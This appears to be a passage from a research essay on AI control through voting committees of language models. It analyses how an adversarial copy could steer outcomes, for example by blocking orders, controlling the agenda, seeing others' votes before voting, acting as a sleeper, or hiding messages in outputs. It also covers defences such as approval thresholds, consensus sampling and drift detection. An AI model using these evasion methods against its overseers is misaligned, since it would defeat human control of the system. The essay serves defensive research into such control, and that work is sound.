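An adversary can also steer a sequence by blocking steps without choosing them. Aspnes proved in 1998 that an adversary who can suppress about √n of n coin tosses can bias any rule for combining them, a result cited in *Byzantine Agreement in Polynomial Time with Near-Optimal Resilience* (2022). This matters for committees that require unanimity, because every voter has a veto. If all three voters must agree and the system skips any order on which they don't, the adversarial voter can block every order to Y. After 400 steps X has about 100 orders and Y has none. With an honest committee, the difference between X's and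 Y's orders would be near zero, with a standard deviation of 10, so the shift is again ten standard deviations. Both committees skip 75% of the orders, so the abstention rate does not reveal the adversary.

Slight influence over every step adds up too. If each step goes the adversary's way 52% of the time, then after 10,000 steps the expected total is four standard deviations from what unbiased steps would give. Dodis describes a proof by Alon and Rabin that majority is the worst rule for combining many slightly biased bits into one. If the result depends on a single step, the adversary still gets its way only 52% of the time. Dodis later proved that no combining rule is safe against an adversary who can slightly bias every bit and also fix a growing number of them outright.

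*Fault-tolerant Computation in the Full Information Model* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Linial, 1995) studies the choice of a whole sequence. It shows that, under any method, some group of t among m players can raise the probability of an outcome from p to at least p^(1−t/m). So even the best method would let one of three players raise the chance of a 300-to-100 split from 10⁻²⁴ to about 10⁻¹⁶. Separate majority votes would let that player raise it to about one half.

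Goldreich and colleagues also give a method that comes close to their lower bound, in which the players generate the entire sequence together instead of tossing one coin after another. Its guarantee includes a constant that may make it worthless for a committee as small as three. Still, the method is a reason to settle as many discretionary choices as possible at once. The purchasing committee could draw up a random allocation of all 400 orders in January and then check each order against it. This works only for choices the committee can foresee.

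### Control of the agenda

An adversarial voter has more power if it also decides what the committee votes on. Suppose three voters are dividing 100 hours of work between testing, documentation and speed. The first cares only about testing, the second only about documentation and the third only about speed. Each new plan in the table beats the plan before it by majority vote.

| Plan | Testing | Documentation | Speed | Voters who prefer it to the previous plan |
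|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 34 | 33 | 33 | |
| First proposal | 35 | 34 | 0 | testing, documentation |
| Second proposal | 0 | 35 | 1 | documentation, speed |
| Third proposal | 1 | 0 | 2 | testing, speed |

After three honest votes, 97 of the 100 hours are unused, and every voter is worse off than at the start.

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, studied majority votes between points in a space with at least two dimensions. Each voter has a favourite point and prefers whatever lies nearer to it. The paper proved that a chain of majority votes leads from any point to any other, unless some point can't lose to any other, which is rare. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to much more general preferences, and showed that the chain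 can end at an option that every voter likes less than some available alternative.

Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) write in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* that to control the outcome, an agenda setter must know every voter's preferences, be able to introduce each new proposal after seeing the last result, and be able to call as many votes as needed. The voters must also vote sincerely on each pair of options, even when they barely prefer one to the other.

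Copies of a language model may meet these conditions more often than legislators do, because they usually judge each proposal on its merits and an adversarial copy can predict their preferences from its own. But McKelvey's 1979 theorem assumes that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. If two of three voters want exactly the same thing, no chain of majority votes can move the committee away from it. Committees that give each copy a different role, such as "security reviewer" or "cost reviewer", lose some of this protection.

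#### When the agenda setter also votes

The theorem assumes that everyone votes sincerely. An adversarial voter doesn't, so in a committee of three it needs only one of the two benign voters to support each proposal. When options vary along a single dimension, sincere majorities always settle on the middle voter's favourite, but an adversarial voter removes even that protection.

For example, a committee decides how many units of a product to keep in stock. Benign voter A thinks 10,000 is ideal, B thinks 12,000 is, and the current level is 11,000. The adversarial voter proposes 9,100, which A prefers because it is 900 from A's ideal instead of 1,000. It then proposes 14,800, which B prefers to 9,100. Next it proposes 5,300, which A prefers to 14,800, and then 18,600, which B prefers to 5,300. After four votes, the stock level is far beyond what either benign voter wanted, and the swings can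 keep growing.

Swings like these are easy to notice and prevent. If no single vote can change the level by more than 1,000, the adversarial voter cannot push it below 9,500 or above 12,500, because neither benign voter will support a small move away from both ideals. Feld and colleagues found a similar effect in two dimensions. They measure disagreement by the radius r of the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every line dividing the voters' favourite points in half. Each vote can move the outcome at most 2r further from its centre. If a rule also limits each move to 6r, a vote taken at a distance of 30r can move the outcome only about 0.2r further out.

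Another defence is a final vote between the end result and the starting point. All three voters would reject the plan with 97 unused hours if they could compare it with the original, and both benign voters would choose 11,000 units over 18,600. A committee can make the same kind of comparison at every checkpoint by voting on whether the current state is better than the last one it approved. The adversarial voter can then get a new state approved only if at least one benign voter prefers it to the last approved one, so widely spaced checkpoints give the adversary fewer chances to repeat the manipulation.

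### Drawing the committee once or at every step

So far we have assumed that the adversarial voter is present at every step, but this depends on how often the system draws its voters. Suppose that 1% of copies are adversarial, the committee has three voters, and the task has 1,000 discretionary steps like those in the worked model. The natural spread of the total is about 32.

| | Drawn once | Redrawn every 100 steps | Redrawn every step |
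|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an adversarial majority at some step | 0.03% | 0.3% | 26% |
| Chance of an adversarial voter at some step | 3% | 26% | practically certain |
| Typical drift when one is present | 500 | 50 per affected block | 15 over the whole run |

A committee drawn once almost never has an adversarial majority, but in 3% of runs it has an adversarial voter at every step. If the committee is redrawn at every step, about 29 steps in 1,000 have an adversarial voter, and together these voters move the total by 15, less than half the natural spread. The average drift over all runs is 15 in every column, because redrawing spreads the adversarial influence across runs without reducing it.

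The drawback of redrawing is that in 26% of runs two adversarial voters sit together at some step and can choose any action there. A committee drawn once is therefore better for tasks in which a single action could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, while a redrawn one suits long tasks in which each step matters little. Redrawing every 100 steps is a compromise. A system can also use both methods, but it then has to identify which steps are critical.

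Using five voters instead of three, redrawn at every step, cuts the chance of an adversarial majority in 1,000 steps to about 1%, but raises the drift from 15 to 19. If 1% of all votes lean the same way, a majority vote among more voters reflects that lean more strongly. With three voters redrawn at every step, drift exceeds the natural spread after about 4,400 steps, assuming that all the adversarial copies push in the same direction.

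Each new draw has to be a separately trained model, since samples of one model share any bad aim.

#### Learning which voter to distrust

A stable committee has the advantage that its members build up a record. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (Stan and Napoletano, 2026) tested this on councils of three language models that checked whether claims were true. The models proposed answers, then challenged or conceded to each other over two more rounds. In the attack, a persistent adversary held one or two of the seats and argued for wrong answers while trying to blend in.

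With no adversary, majority voting was right 73.4% of the time. One adversarial voter reduced this to 57.3%, and two reduced it to 36.9%. Stan and Napoletano estimated each voter's reliability from about 25 questions with known answers. Voters who were usually wrong received a negative weight, so their support for an answer counted against it. With the most detailed version of this method, accuracy was 81.2% with one adversary and 89.2% with two. Accuracy was higher with two because a voter who is reliably wrong provides information about which answer is right.

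Discussion made the attack more effective because honest models changed their answers under coordinated challenges. With two adversaries, a simpler version of the method was right 93.3% of the time when it used only the first answers and 73.6% when it used the whole discussion.

The method has two weaknesses that matter when choosing between fixed and redrawn committees. It often fails when the adversary changes seats with each question, because there is no stable record to learn from. It also fails against a "sleeper" that turns hostile only after the system has estimated its reliability. Refitting the weights on later questions can catch a sleeper, but only after it has done some damage.

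Steering is harder to catch than either, because the adversarial voter doesn't need to give a wrong answer. In the purchasing example, every vote for X is correct, so that voter would get a perfect score on a test with known answers.

### Detecting drift

Somebody who suspects that X is the beneficiary can quickly identify the adversarial voter from the log of votes. A benign voter in the worked model would choose X twenty times in a row about once in a million attempts. A cautious adversary could choose X only 60% of the time. Over 400 steps, this shifts the total by two standard deviations, but the voter's own count of 240 votes for X is four standard deviations above the expected 200. The voter's own record is more sensitive because the committee's other votes dilute the effect on the total.

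This depends on every voter committing to its vote before seeing the others. A voter that sees the other two votes first can vote for X when they split and for Y when they agree. It then controls as many decisions as before, but its own votes divide evenly between X and Y. Its bias is visible only to someone who looks separately at the split decisions, where it chose X every time. Ordinary code can prevent this by collecting all the votes before revealing any.

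The harder problem is that nobody knows the adversary's goal. An agent that writes software makes thousands of discretionary choices, and nobody has labelled which party each one favours. A useful first measurement is how often two benign copies choose differently at the same step. If they differ on 2% of steps, one adversarial voter on a committee of three can decide at most about 2% of steps by voting, although it may still be able to change what the committee considers.

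#### Planting an adversarial voter

A more direct test is to put a known adversarial voter in the committee and see how much it changes the outcome. The tester picks a goal, such as favouring one supplier or adding an unnecessary dependency to a program, and instructs one copy to pursue it using only actions that the others would accept. The tester then runs the same tasks with the planted copy and with an honest copy in its place, and compares where the trajectories end. The tester knows what to measure because they chose the goal.

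Smaller effects take more runs to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of one standard deviation at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about 16 runs of each kind. A shift of half a standard deviation takes about 63 of each, and a shift of a fifth takes nearly 400. The tester should choose the measurement before looking at the results, because on average one in twenty unrelated measurements will cross the 5% threshold by chance.

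The timing of the measurement also matters. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) describes experiments that planted 1, 5 or 10 extremist agents in groups of language models and measured the groups' drift after every round. In a simulated financial crisis, the drift grew over all five rounds, and with 1 or 5 extremists it was still changing when the runs stopped. In a simulated epidemic, more than 96% of the drift appeared in the first round. In a simulated election, groups running Claude Sonnet 4.6 drifted almost as far as the others in the first round and then largely recovered. A test of only the first round would have underestimated the final drift in the financial crisis and overestimated it for the Claude groups in the election. These groups held discussions and didn't vote on actions, so the effect sizes may not carry over to committees.

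A test with a planted voter shows only what that voter managed to do. If the voter's instructions are vague, or it doesn't fully follow them, the committee will look safer than it is. The tester should try several goals, let the planted voter learn from earlier attempts, and place it in every position in the system, including the one that drafts the options.

The operator can then use the honest runs as a baseline for real use. Suppose the operator draws a committee once per run, so that 3% of runs contain an adversarial voter, and that the voter shifts the measured total by much more than the natural spread. If the operator investigates every run more than two standard deviations from the average, about 40% of the investigations will find an adversarial voter. With a threshold of three standard deviations, about 92% will.

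## Choosing among several acceptable actions

A step often has several acceptable actions, which lets an adversarial voter steer a sequence and can also stop a committee from correcting ordinary errors. In Christiano's example, a question has 99 good answers and one bad one. Each copy of the policy picks one of the 100 at random, so it fails 1% of the time. If copies with good answers can't agree with each other, nothing in the votes distinguishes the bad answer, so any rule that treats all answers alike will choose it 1% of the time, however many copies vote.

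The committee can solve this problem if its copies can recognise good answers they didn't produce. Suppose a copy approves a good answer 60% of the time and the bad one 40% of the time. If 101 copies judge each proposed answer and the committee accepts it when a majority approves, it accepts 98% of good answers and 2% of bad ones. About 0.02% of accepted answers are then bad. This weak ability to judge is enough as long as the copies' misjudgements are independent.

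### How much influence each rule leaves the adversary

A committee that can recognise acceptable answers still has to choose one of them. The purchasing model is useful again for comparing ways of choosing. In it, two benign voters choose at random between suppliers X and Y, one adversarial voter always votes for X, and the majority vote drifts towards X by ½ per step.

Christiano's three-agent vote draws at random from the proposals with the most approvals, and here it does worse than a majority vote. If benign voters approve everything acceptable, they all approve both suppliers. The adversarial voter proposes X and approves only X, so X always has one more approval than Y and is chosen for every order. The drift is 1 per step, and adding benign voters doesn't reduce it.

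A better rule only checks whether each proposal passes a threshold. Each of N voters makes a proposal, the committee keeps every proposal that a majority approves, and ordinary code draws one of these at random. In this model the benign voters are enough to pass every proposal, so the adversarial voter can influence the outcome only through its own proposal, which is drawn on average once in N steps. The other proposals average zero, so the drift is 1/N per step.

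| Rule | 3 voters | 11 voters | 21 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw from the most approved | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Majority vote | 200 | 98 | 70 |
| Draw from all that pass a threshold | 133 | 36 | 19 |

The table gives the drift over 400 orders, where the natural spread is 20. With the threshold rule, the drift over T steps is T/N and the spread is √T, so the two are equal with √T voters. For 400 steps, that is 20 voters, compared with about 255 benign voters under a majority vote.

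The draw must be over all proposals, including duplicates. If nineteen benign voters propose Y and one adversarial voter proposes X, the draw selects X with probability 1/20, whereas a draw over distinct options would select it with probability 1/2. The code should make the draw only after all the proposals and approvals are in, so that no voter can adapt to the result.

#### What the threshold must still catch

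The random draw is as likely to pick a barely acceptable proposal as an excellent one, so only the threshold keeps harmful proposals out. Suppose each benign voter approves a harmful proposal 33.6% of the time, the rate at which the language model in the earlier example accepted wrong answers to mathematics problems. In a committee of 20 with one adversarial voter, a harmful proposal has a 6.8% chance of getting the 11 approvals it needs, and the draw then picks it about one time in 20. If the adversarial voter proposes a harmful action at each of 400 steps, it has a 74% chance of succeeding at least once.

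Raising the threshold to 15 approvals cuts that chance to 0.8%. If benign voters approve acceptable proposals 90% of the time, about 97% of those proposals still pass when the adversarial voter opposes them. However, the adversarial voter's approval now matters for borderline proposals, which raises the drift from 0.05 to about 0.06 per step. A committee can use the higher threshold for steps that could do serious harm and the lower one for the rest.

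These figures assume that benign voters make mistakes independently. If the adversarial voter finds a trick that gets 80.6% approval, as the earlier tricks did against Llama-3-70B, its harmful proposals reach 15 approvals about 85% of the time.

### Consensus sampling

Judges can't detect some harms, such as a message hidden in an image (steganography) or a security flaw in a long program that nobody can find by reading the code. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, cite proofs that inspection can't reliably detect some harms of this kind, however capable the inspector is. Their method measures how likely each model would have been to produce the same output, rather than asking the models to judge it.

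A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives the probability that the model would write exactly that text. If one model writes a program and a second model would have written it with nearly the same probability, the program is about as safe as if the second model had written it, even if the first is adversarial. If the first model was far more likely to write it, something specific to that model may have shaped the program.

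*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) used the same idea to stop models from reproducing copyrighted works. The method splits the training data so that each protected work appears in only one half, trains a model on each half, and samples only outputs to which both models give high probability. If one model memorises a poem, the method is very unlikely to output it, because the other model would almost never write it.

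#### The pointwise median

One natural way to combine several models is to give each output the median of the probabilities the models assign to it, then rescale these medians to add up to 1. If most of the models are benign, the adversarial ones can't push the median outside the range of probabilities that the benign models assign.

The risk also depends on how much the benign models overlap. Let Δ be the sum, over all outputs, of the lowest probability that any benign model assigns to each output. Δ ranges from 0, for models that never produce the same output, to 1, for identical models. Kalai and colleagues prove that the median distribution's chance of producing an unsafe output is at most the sum of the benign models' chances of doing so, divided by Δ.

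Nobody knows how to sample efficiently from the median distribution, and the bound requires knowing how much the benign models overlap. Consensus sampling avoids both problems by sometimes abstaining.

#### The algorithm

The operator gives the algorithm k models, a maximum number of rounds R, and the number s of models that the operator assumes are benign, without knowing which ones they are.

1. Pick one of the k models at random and sample an output y from it.
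2. Compute the probability that each of the k models assigns to y, and sort these from smallest to largest.
3. Divide the average of the s smallest by the average of all k. Return y with this probability.
4. If the algorithm doesn't return y, start again from step 1, for up to R rounds.
5. If no round returns an output, abstain.

The first step produces y with probability equal to the average of the k models' probabilities for y, and the third multiplies this by the ratio, so a round returns y with probability equal to the average of the s smallest. That is never more than the average over the benign models, whichever they are, so the chance that one round returns an unsafe output is at most the average risk of the s safest models. Over R rounds, the chance is at most R times that average, for every prompt and every definition of "unsafe".

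Let Z be the sum, over all outputs, of the average of the s smallest probabilities for each output. Z is the chance that one round returns an output, so the algorithm abstains with probability (1−Z)^R, the chance that all R rounds return nothing.

#### A worked example

Suppose two benign models and one adversarial model choose among three good outputs, a, b and c, and one harmful output. The operator sets s = 2.

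| Output | Benign model 1 | Benign model 2 | Adversarial model | Average of two smallest | Average of all three | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 60% | 30% | 10% | 20% | 33.3% | 60% |
| b | 30% | 60% | 0% | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| c | 9% | 9% | 0% | 4.5% | 6% | 75% |
| harmful | 1% | 1% | 90% | 1% | 30.7% | 3.3% |

A sample from a randomly chosen model is harmful 30.7% of the time. Consensus sampling draws the harmful output just as often but rejects 97% of those draws. Averaging the two smallest probabilities that the models assign to each output, then summing over all outputs, gives Z = 40.5%.

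| Rounds | Abstains | Returns the harmful output | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.5% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 2 | 35% | 1.6% | 2% |
| 3 | 21% | 1.9% | 3% |
| 5 | 7.5% | 2.3% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 2.5% | 10% |

2.5% of the returned outputs are harmful, however many rounds the operator allows. Extra rounds only make the algorithm return an output more often. The median distribution would do slightly better here, with 1.4% of outputs harmful.

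Both figures are worse than the 1% risk of a benign model. Consensus sampling protects a committee against its adversarial members but doesn't make the benign ones safer, so it is most useful when a benign model would almost never cause the harm. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being adversarial and a benign copy causes the harm once in a million outputs. A committee of three with s = 2 and ten rounds has two or more adversarial members 0.03% of the time, and otherwise causes the harm at most once in 100,000 outputs. In the talk *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai (2025) gave the opposite case: if attackers can get a model to misbehave perhaps 5% of the time, multiplying the risk by ten leaves a limit that is not very useful.

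#### Choosing s, and what is left for steering

With s = 1, the risk limit holds even if only one model is benign, but any one model can force the committee to abstain by assigning zero probability to everything the others write. When more than half of the models are benign and s equals the number of benign models, the upper limit on the chance of abstaining depends only on how much the benign models overlap. For three models with s = 2 and an overlap of 0.2, the chance of abstaining is at most 0.9^R. Kalai and colleagues also prove that no other method can abstain less without a higher worst-case risk.

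The risk limit gives no protection against steering. A benign model chooses supplier X half the time, so with two or more rounds, a limit of R times the benign rate permits any outcome. The algorithm itself does limit steering. With two benign models and one that always chooses X, the average of the two smallest probabilities is ½ for X and ¼ for Y. Two thirds of the returned orders therefore go to X, a drift of ⅓ per step, the same as the threshold rule with three voters. In general, one adversarial model causes a drift of 1/(2s−1), which is again 1/N when the number of models N is odd and s is just over half of N.

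### Experiments with consensus sampling

Kalai and colleagues first tested the algorithm on strings of 64 random bits. One benign source was uniform, and the other made each bit a one 52% of the time. The adversarial source fixed the bits at 1 to 16 secretly chosen positions to spell out a message, and an output was unsafe if it contained that message. They ran 20,000 trials per setting. The algorithm suppressed long messages much more strongly than short ones, because a benign source often produces a one-bit message by chance. If the 52% bias is ignored, the formulas imply that two thirds of returned strings contain a one-bit message and about 0.003% contain a 16-bit one.

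In the second experiment, two sources generated ordinary images and the third hid a fictitious 20-digit credit card number in images from Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images as sequences of tokens. The decoder recovered the number from all 150 of the third source's images. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned any of the third source's images. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

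With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe outputs could still be as high as about 12%. The test was also easy in two respects. The ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. The adversarial source gave its own image a probability of one and every other image a probability of zero, which makes its images as conspicuous as possible. Here Z is one half, so the algorithm should abstain on 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6% of prompts, which is close to what happened. The experiment confirms the arithmetic but provides little evidence about how the algorithm would perform with models from different developers or an adversary that imitates them.

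### When benign models overlap too little

Two good models can write equally good reports that share almost no sentences. Suppose a text has 500 places where either of two wordings would do. One model chooses the first wording 60% of the time and the other 40% of the time, with each choice independent. Their distributions overlap by 80% at any one place, but by less than 0.004% over the whole text. If the third member of the committee is adversarial and never writes what they write, the algorithm needs more than 160,000 rounds for a 95% chance of returning an answer, and the risk limit grows by the same factor.

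Real texts may overlap more than this because, as Kalai and colleagues note, a model that has adopted a style tends to keep it. But the measurements so far are discouraging. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) ran consensus sampling on committees of language models they had trained. In one test, two models had each learned to begin their answers with a different word, and that difference alone made the algorithm abstain on every request.

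In another test, four copies of Qwen2.5-7B learned to classify users' requests, and between one and three of them also learned to give bad medical advice. With s = 1 and 20 rounds, the algorithm returned about 90% of the classifications, which are short and have a fixed format, but only one or two of 80 free-text medical answers. When one of the four models was bad and the operator set s = 3, it returned 78 of the 80 medical answers, one of which was harmful. That setting is safe only if the operator is right that three models are benign. The three benign models learned from the same data with different random seeds, so models from separate developers would probably overlap less.

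#### Agreement at every token

Narang and colleagues also applied the agreement rule to each token. The simplest version gives each possible next token the lowest probability any model assigns it, then rescales the probabilities. A second version starts from the original model that all four share and keeps only the changes that every copy made in the same direction. Both versions answered every request.

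With three bad models out of four, the first version gave harmful advice in 13 of 80 answers, the second in 3, and a single model trained on the pooled data in 34. The second version depends on the original model being benign. Narang and colleagues also tried using the third-highest of the four probabilities, so that one dissenting model can't block a token. This gave 1 harmful answer with one bad model, 13 with two, and 36 with three, because three bad models are enough to meet the quorum on their own.

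Token-level rules have a much weaker guarantee, because each rescaling multiplies the limit on risk. If the models overlap by 95% at each token, the limit for a 500-token text is more than 100 billion times the risk of the safest model. The measured results are therefore better evidence for these rules than the proof is. Taking the minimum over an agent's whole history, instead of rescaling at each step, gives a guarantee for the entire sequence.

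#### Making outputs overlap

Short outputs are the easiest way to keep differences in wording from reducing the overlap between models. For a yes-or-no decision, two models overlap exactly as much as their answers agree. For discretionary choices, a committee can collect proposals, number those that pass the approval threshold, and apply consensus sampling to the models' choice of number, so that only differences in preference affect the overlap.

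Kalai and colleagues suggest other approaches, such as training models to stay close to one small trusted model, or letting large models write short hints that the small one turns into the output. They also describe a version that multiplies the chance of acceptance by 2^L, capped at one. This makes abstention much rarer when overlap is low, but also multiplies the risk limit by 2^L.

Access to the probabilities can also be an obstacle, because a model must be able to score text that another model wrote, and commercial services often return probabilities for only a few tokens. Narang and colleagues got the five most likely tokens from GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and up to twenty from Kimi K2.6, and two models' lists often had no token in common. Models that reason before answering pose a further problem, because nobody can compute the exact probability of their final answer, which is a sum over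 every line of reasoning that could have led to it.

### Repeated calls

All these limits apply to a single prompt. The risks of an unsafe output can add up over many calls, and the total still doesn't include the risk from steering, where no single output is unsafe.

Kalai and colleagues measure an adversary's remaining influence in bits. The R rounds are equivalent to drawing R drafts from the benign models and letting the adversary return one of them or none. That choice carries at most log₂(R+1) bits, or about 3.5 bits when R is ten. Over 400 calls the limit rises to about 1,400 bits, enough for a hidden message of about 170 characters.

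Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proved that leaks of this kind can accumulate under the copyright guarantee from which consensus sampling was developed. That guarantee allows each answer to differ by at most k bits from what a model without access to the protected work would write. For any k above zero, Cohen constructed models that satisfy the guarantee but let a user recover the entire training set with more than 99% probability by asking enough questions. The number of questions needed grows only polynomially with the size of the data and with 1/k.

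For example, a coin that lands heads 55% of the time is within 0.14 bits of a fair coin on every toss, but about 540 tosses are enough to identify the direction of its bias with 99% confidence.

### Abstaining, and trying not to

Abstention is useful when someone else can make the decision. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) measures how much accuracy a committee gains by answering only when its members agree. Its panel of four models from different families answered questions that each have one right answer.

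| Questions | Accuracy on all questions | Share answered when all four agree | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 97.3% | 93.5% | 98.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 70.0% | 33.3% | 100% |

On MATH-500, the panel would make 4.4 errors per 100 questions if it answered them all. If it answered only when all four models agreed, it would make about 0.4 errors and hand 15 questions to someone else. If it required only three to agree, it would make 1.4 errors and hand off about 6 questions. The method works less well where models make the same mistakes. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, only 76.9% of unanimous answers were right.

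Adjusting the required level of agreement is less useful for discretionary choices, because benign voters can all be right and still disagree. A committee that requires identical answers would abstain on most of these choices, so the threshold rule is based on approval instead. An adversarial voter can also benefit from abstention by blocking orders it dislikes until a tired reviewer starts approving them unread or a default option takes effect. The default option should therefore be chosen as carefully as the voting rule.

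#### Reliable Consensus Sampling

Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026; first version December 2025) proposed Reliable Consensus Sampling, a version of consensus sampling that never abstains, in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*. It runs the same R rounds but records every rejected output and its chance of acceptance. If all the rounds fail, a "trace phase" keeps up to s of the recorded outputs, choosing those with the highest chances. It scores each one by adding the k largest probabilities that the models assigned to it, where k is the number of models outside the assumed benign group, and returns the output with the highest total.

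The proof bounds the risk by R times the average risk of the benign models, plus (1−Z)^R times the chance that the trace phase returns something unsafe. The second term is negligible only if R is large compared with 1/Z, but *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* treats it as negligible because Z is above zero and R grows. The proof puts no useful limit on the trace phase's own risk, and its final bound assumes that R is no larger than the number of models.

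In the three-model example above, this assumption allows at most three rounds. With three rounds, the algorithm reaches the trace phase 21% of the time, and about half of those cases end in the harmful output. The adversarial model gave the harmful output a probability of 90%, which is higher than the 60% that the best good outputs can reach. The total risk is 12.4%, compared with 1.9% for ordinary consensus sampling and a claimed limit of 3% plus a negligible amount. With ten rounds, the extra risk almost disappears because the algorithm rarely reaches the trace phase. The algorithm is therefore least safe when the benign models overlap little, which is when ordinary consensus sampling would abstain most.

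Cui and colleagues tested both methods on simulated committees. They built the benign models' probabilities from the outputs of three Qwen models on safety tests and altered these to make the adversarial models' probabilities.

| Method and setting | Output from a benign model | Abstains | Output from an adversarial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus sampling, adversarial minority | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% |
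| Reliable version, adversarial minority | 82.9% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Consensus sampling, colluding adversaries | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% |
| Reliable version, colluding adversaries | 67.9% | 0% | 32.1% |

The reliable version returned benign models' outputs far more often than the original, and a larger share of its answers came from benign models. But it also returned adversarial models' outputs about twice as often, because it answered requests on which the original would have abstained. The original is therefore safer in these tests if a person can take over when it abstains, but the reliable version is better if the system has to answer every time.

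The test counts outputs by which model wrote them, whereas the theorem bounds how often outputs are harmful. These two quantities can differ greatly because an adversarial model can write a good answer, and consensus sampling accepts such an answer by design if the benign models would have written it too.

Cui and colleagues also add a feedback step. When someone later finds that an output was unsafe, the system looks up which model gave it the highest probability and excludes that model from similar tasks. In their simulations, this identified an adversarial model about 90% of the time. The step works only if someone discovers the harm, which is unlikely for a hidden message or a well-concealed security flaw.

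## When all the voters fail together

Majority voting, approval thresholds and consensus sampling all need some voters to be right where others are wrong, but some cases mislead every voter. Suppose each voter in a committee errs on 1% of steps, all the voters err together on one step in a thousand, and the rest of their errors are independent.

| Voters per step | One step fails | 1,000-step task fails | The same task if all errors were independent |
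|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99.996% | 99.996% |
| 3 | 0.124% | 71% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.101% | 63% | 0.98% |
| 9 | 0.100% | 63% | 0.0012% |

Going from one voter to three removes almost 90% of the errors. Adding more voters after that removes at most about a fifth of what remains, because the committee still fails on the one step in a thousand that misleads everyone. A task of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of including at least one such step. Extra votes don't make these steps rarer, and they would have to occur less than once in 100,000 steps to bring the task's failure rate down to 1%.

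### The effective number of voters

Two voters' errors are correlated if one is more likely to err when the other does. The correlation ρ is 0 when their errors are unrelated and 1 when they always err together. Researchers often describe a correlated committee by its effective number of voters, which is the size of the independent committee whose share of correct votes would vary equally from one decision to the next. For N voters with correlation ρ between each pair, it is

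N / (1 + (N−1)ρ).

Fifteen voters at ρ = 0.3 count as 15/5.2, or about three, independent voters. As N grows, this effective number approaches 1/ρ, so a thousand voters at the same correlation count as only 3.3. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses the effective number in a normal approximation to the committee's accuracy. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a committee of fifteen independent voters is right 95% of the time, but the approximation gives only about 77% at ρ = 0.3.

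The effective number of voters is an average, and it can badly mislead anyone who needs high reliability. In the committee from the table, ρ is about 0.1, so the effective number never exceeds ten. Ten independent voters who each err 1% of the time would fail about once in 80 million decisions, but this committee fails once in a thousand, however large it is.

A second committee has voters who err 10.8% of the time on 9.3% of steps and never on the others. Its voters have the same average error rate and correlation as the first committee's, but with 21 voters it fails only about once in four million steps, and adding voters lowers the rate further. *Odds Law* proves the general rule that explains the difference. If the voters' shared circumstances never push them below an even chance of being right, correlation means that more voters are needed, but the committee's error rate still approaches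 zero as it grows. Otherwise, adding voters cannot bring the error rate below the share of cases on which they fall below an even chance.

When the voters are samples from one model, ρ measures how much the difficulty of the questions varies for that model. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* tested this with 13 open models and up to 30 samples per question. On school mathematics problems, the chance that at least one sample was right rose from 34.3% with one sample to 54.4% with thirty, but plurality voting captured almost none of that gain. On questions that ask for a rough numerical estimate, about 87% of the squared error was common to all of a model's samples, so averaging removed only about 6% of the error. The models were small, and most answered before reasoning, so their accuracy was low by current standards.

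A better way of counting votes doesn't remove the error floor. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) studies a symmetric model in which equally accurate voters share one hidden source of error. It proves that majority voting is the best way to combine the votes in this model, but that its error rate still tends to a limit above zero as more voters are added. Lowering that limit requires different voters, better information, or a check that doesn't depend on the votes.

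### How often models fail together

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 13% by chance. On the second, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the three wrong options.

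Pairs of models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. On the second leaderboard, a one-standard-deviation rise in one model's accuracy was associated with 5.5 points more agreement, compared with 2.2 points for a shared developer. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. Some of the agreement may come from questions whose official answer is wrong. The measure also doesn't include how often two models are wrong at the same time.

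Li and Hai measured that more directly in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (July 2026). They asked 28 models to approve or reject items in four tasks: checking claims against evidence, checking maths solutions, reviewing code, and telling true answers from common misconceptions. Each model judged every item four times, for a total of 174,384 votes. Li and Hai treat each vote as a hidden score that falls on one side of a cutoff, and estimate the correlation between two voters' hidden scores. This correlation is higher than the correlation between the votes (0.6 between hidden scores corresponds to about 0.41 between the errors of two voters who are each right half the time), so it shouldn't be used in the formula for the effective number of voters.

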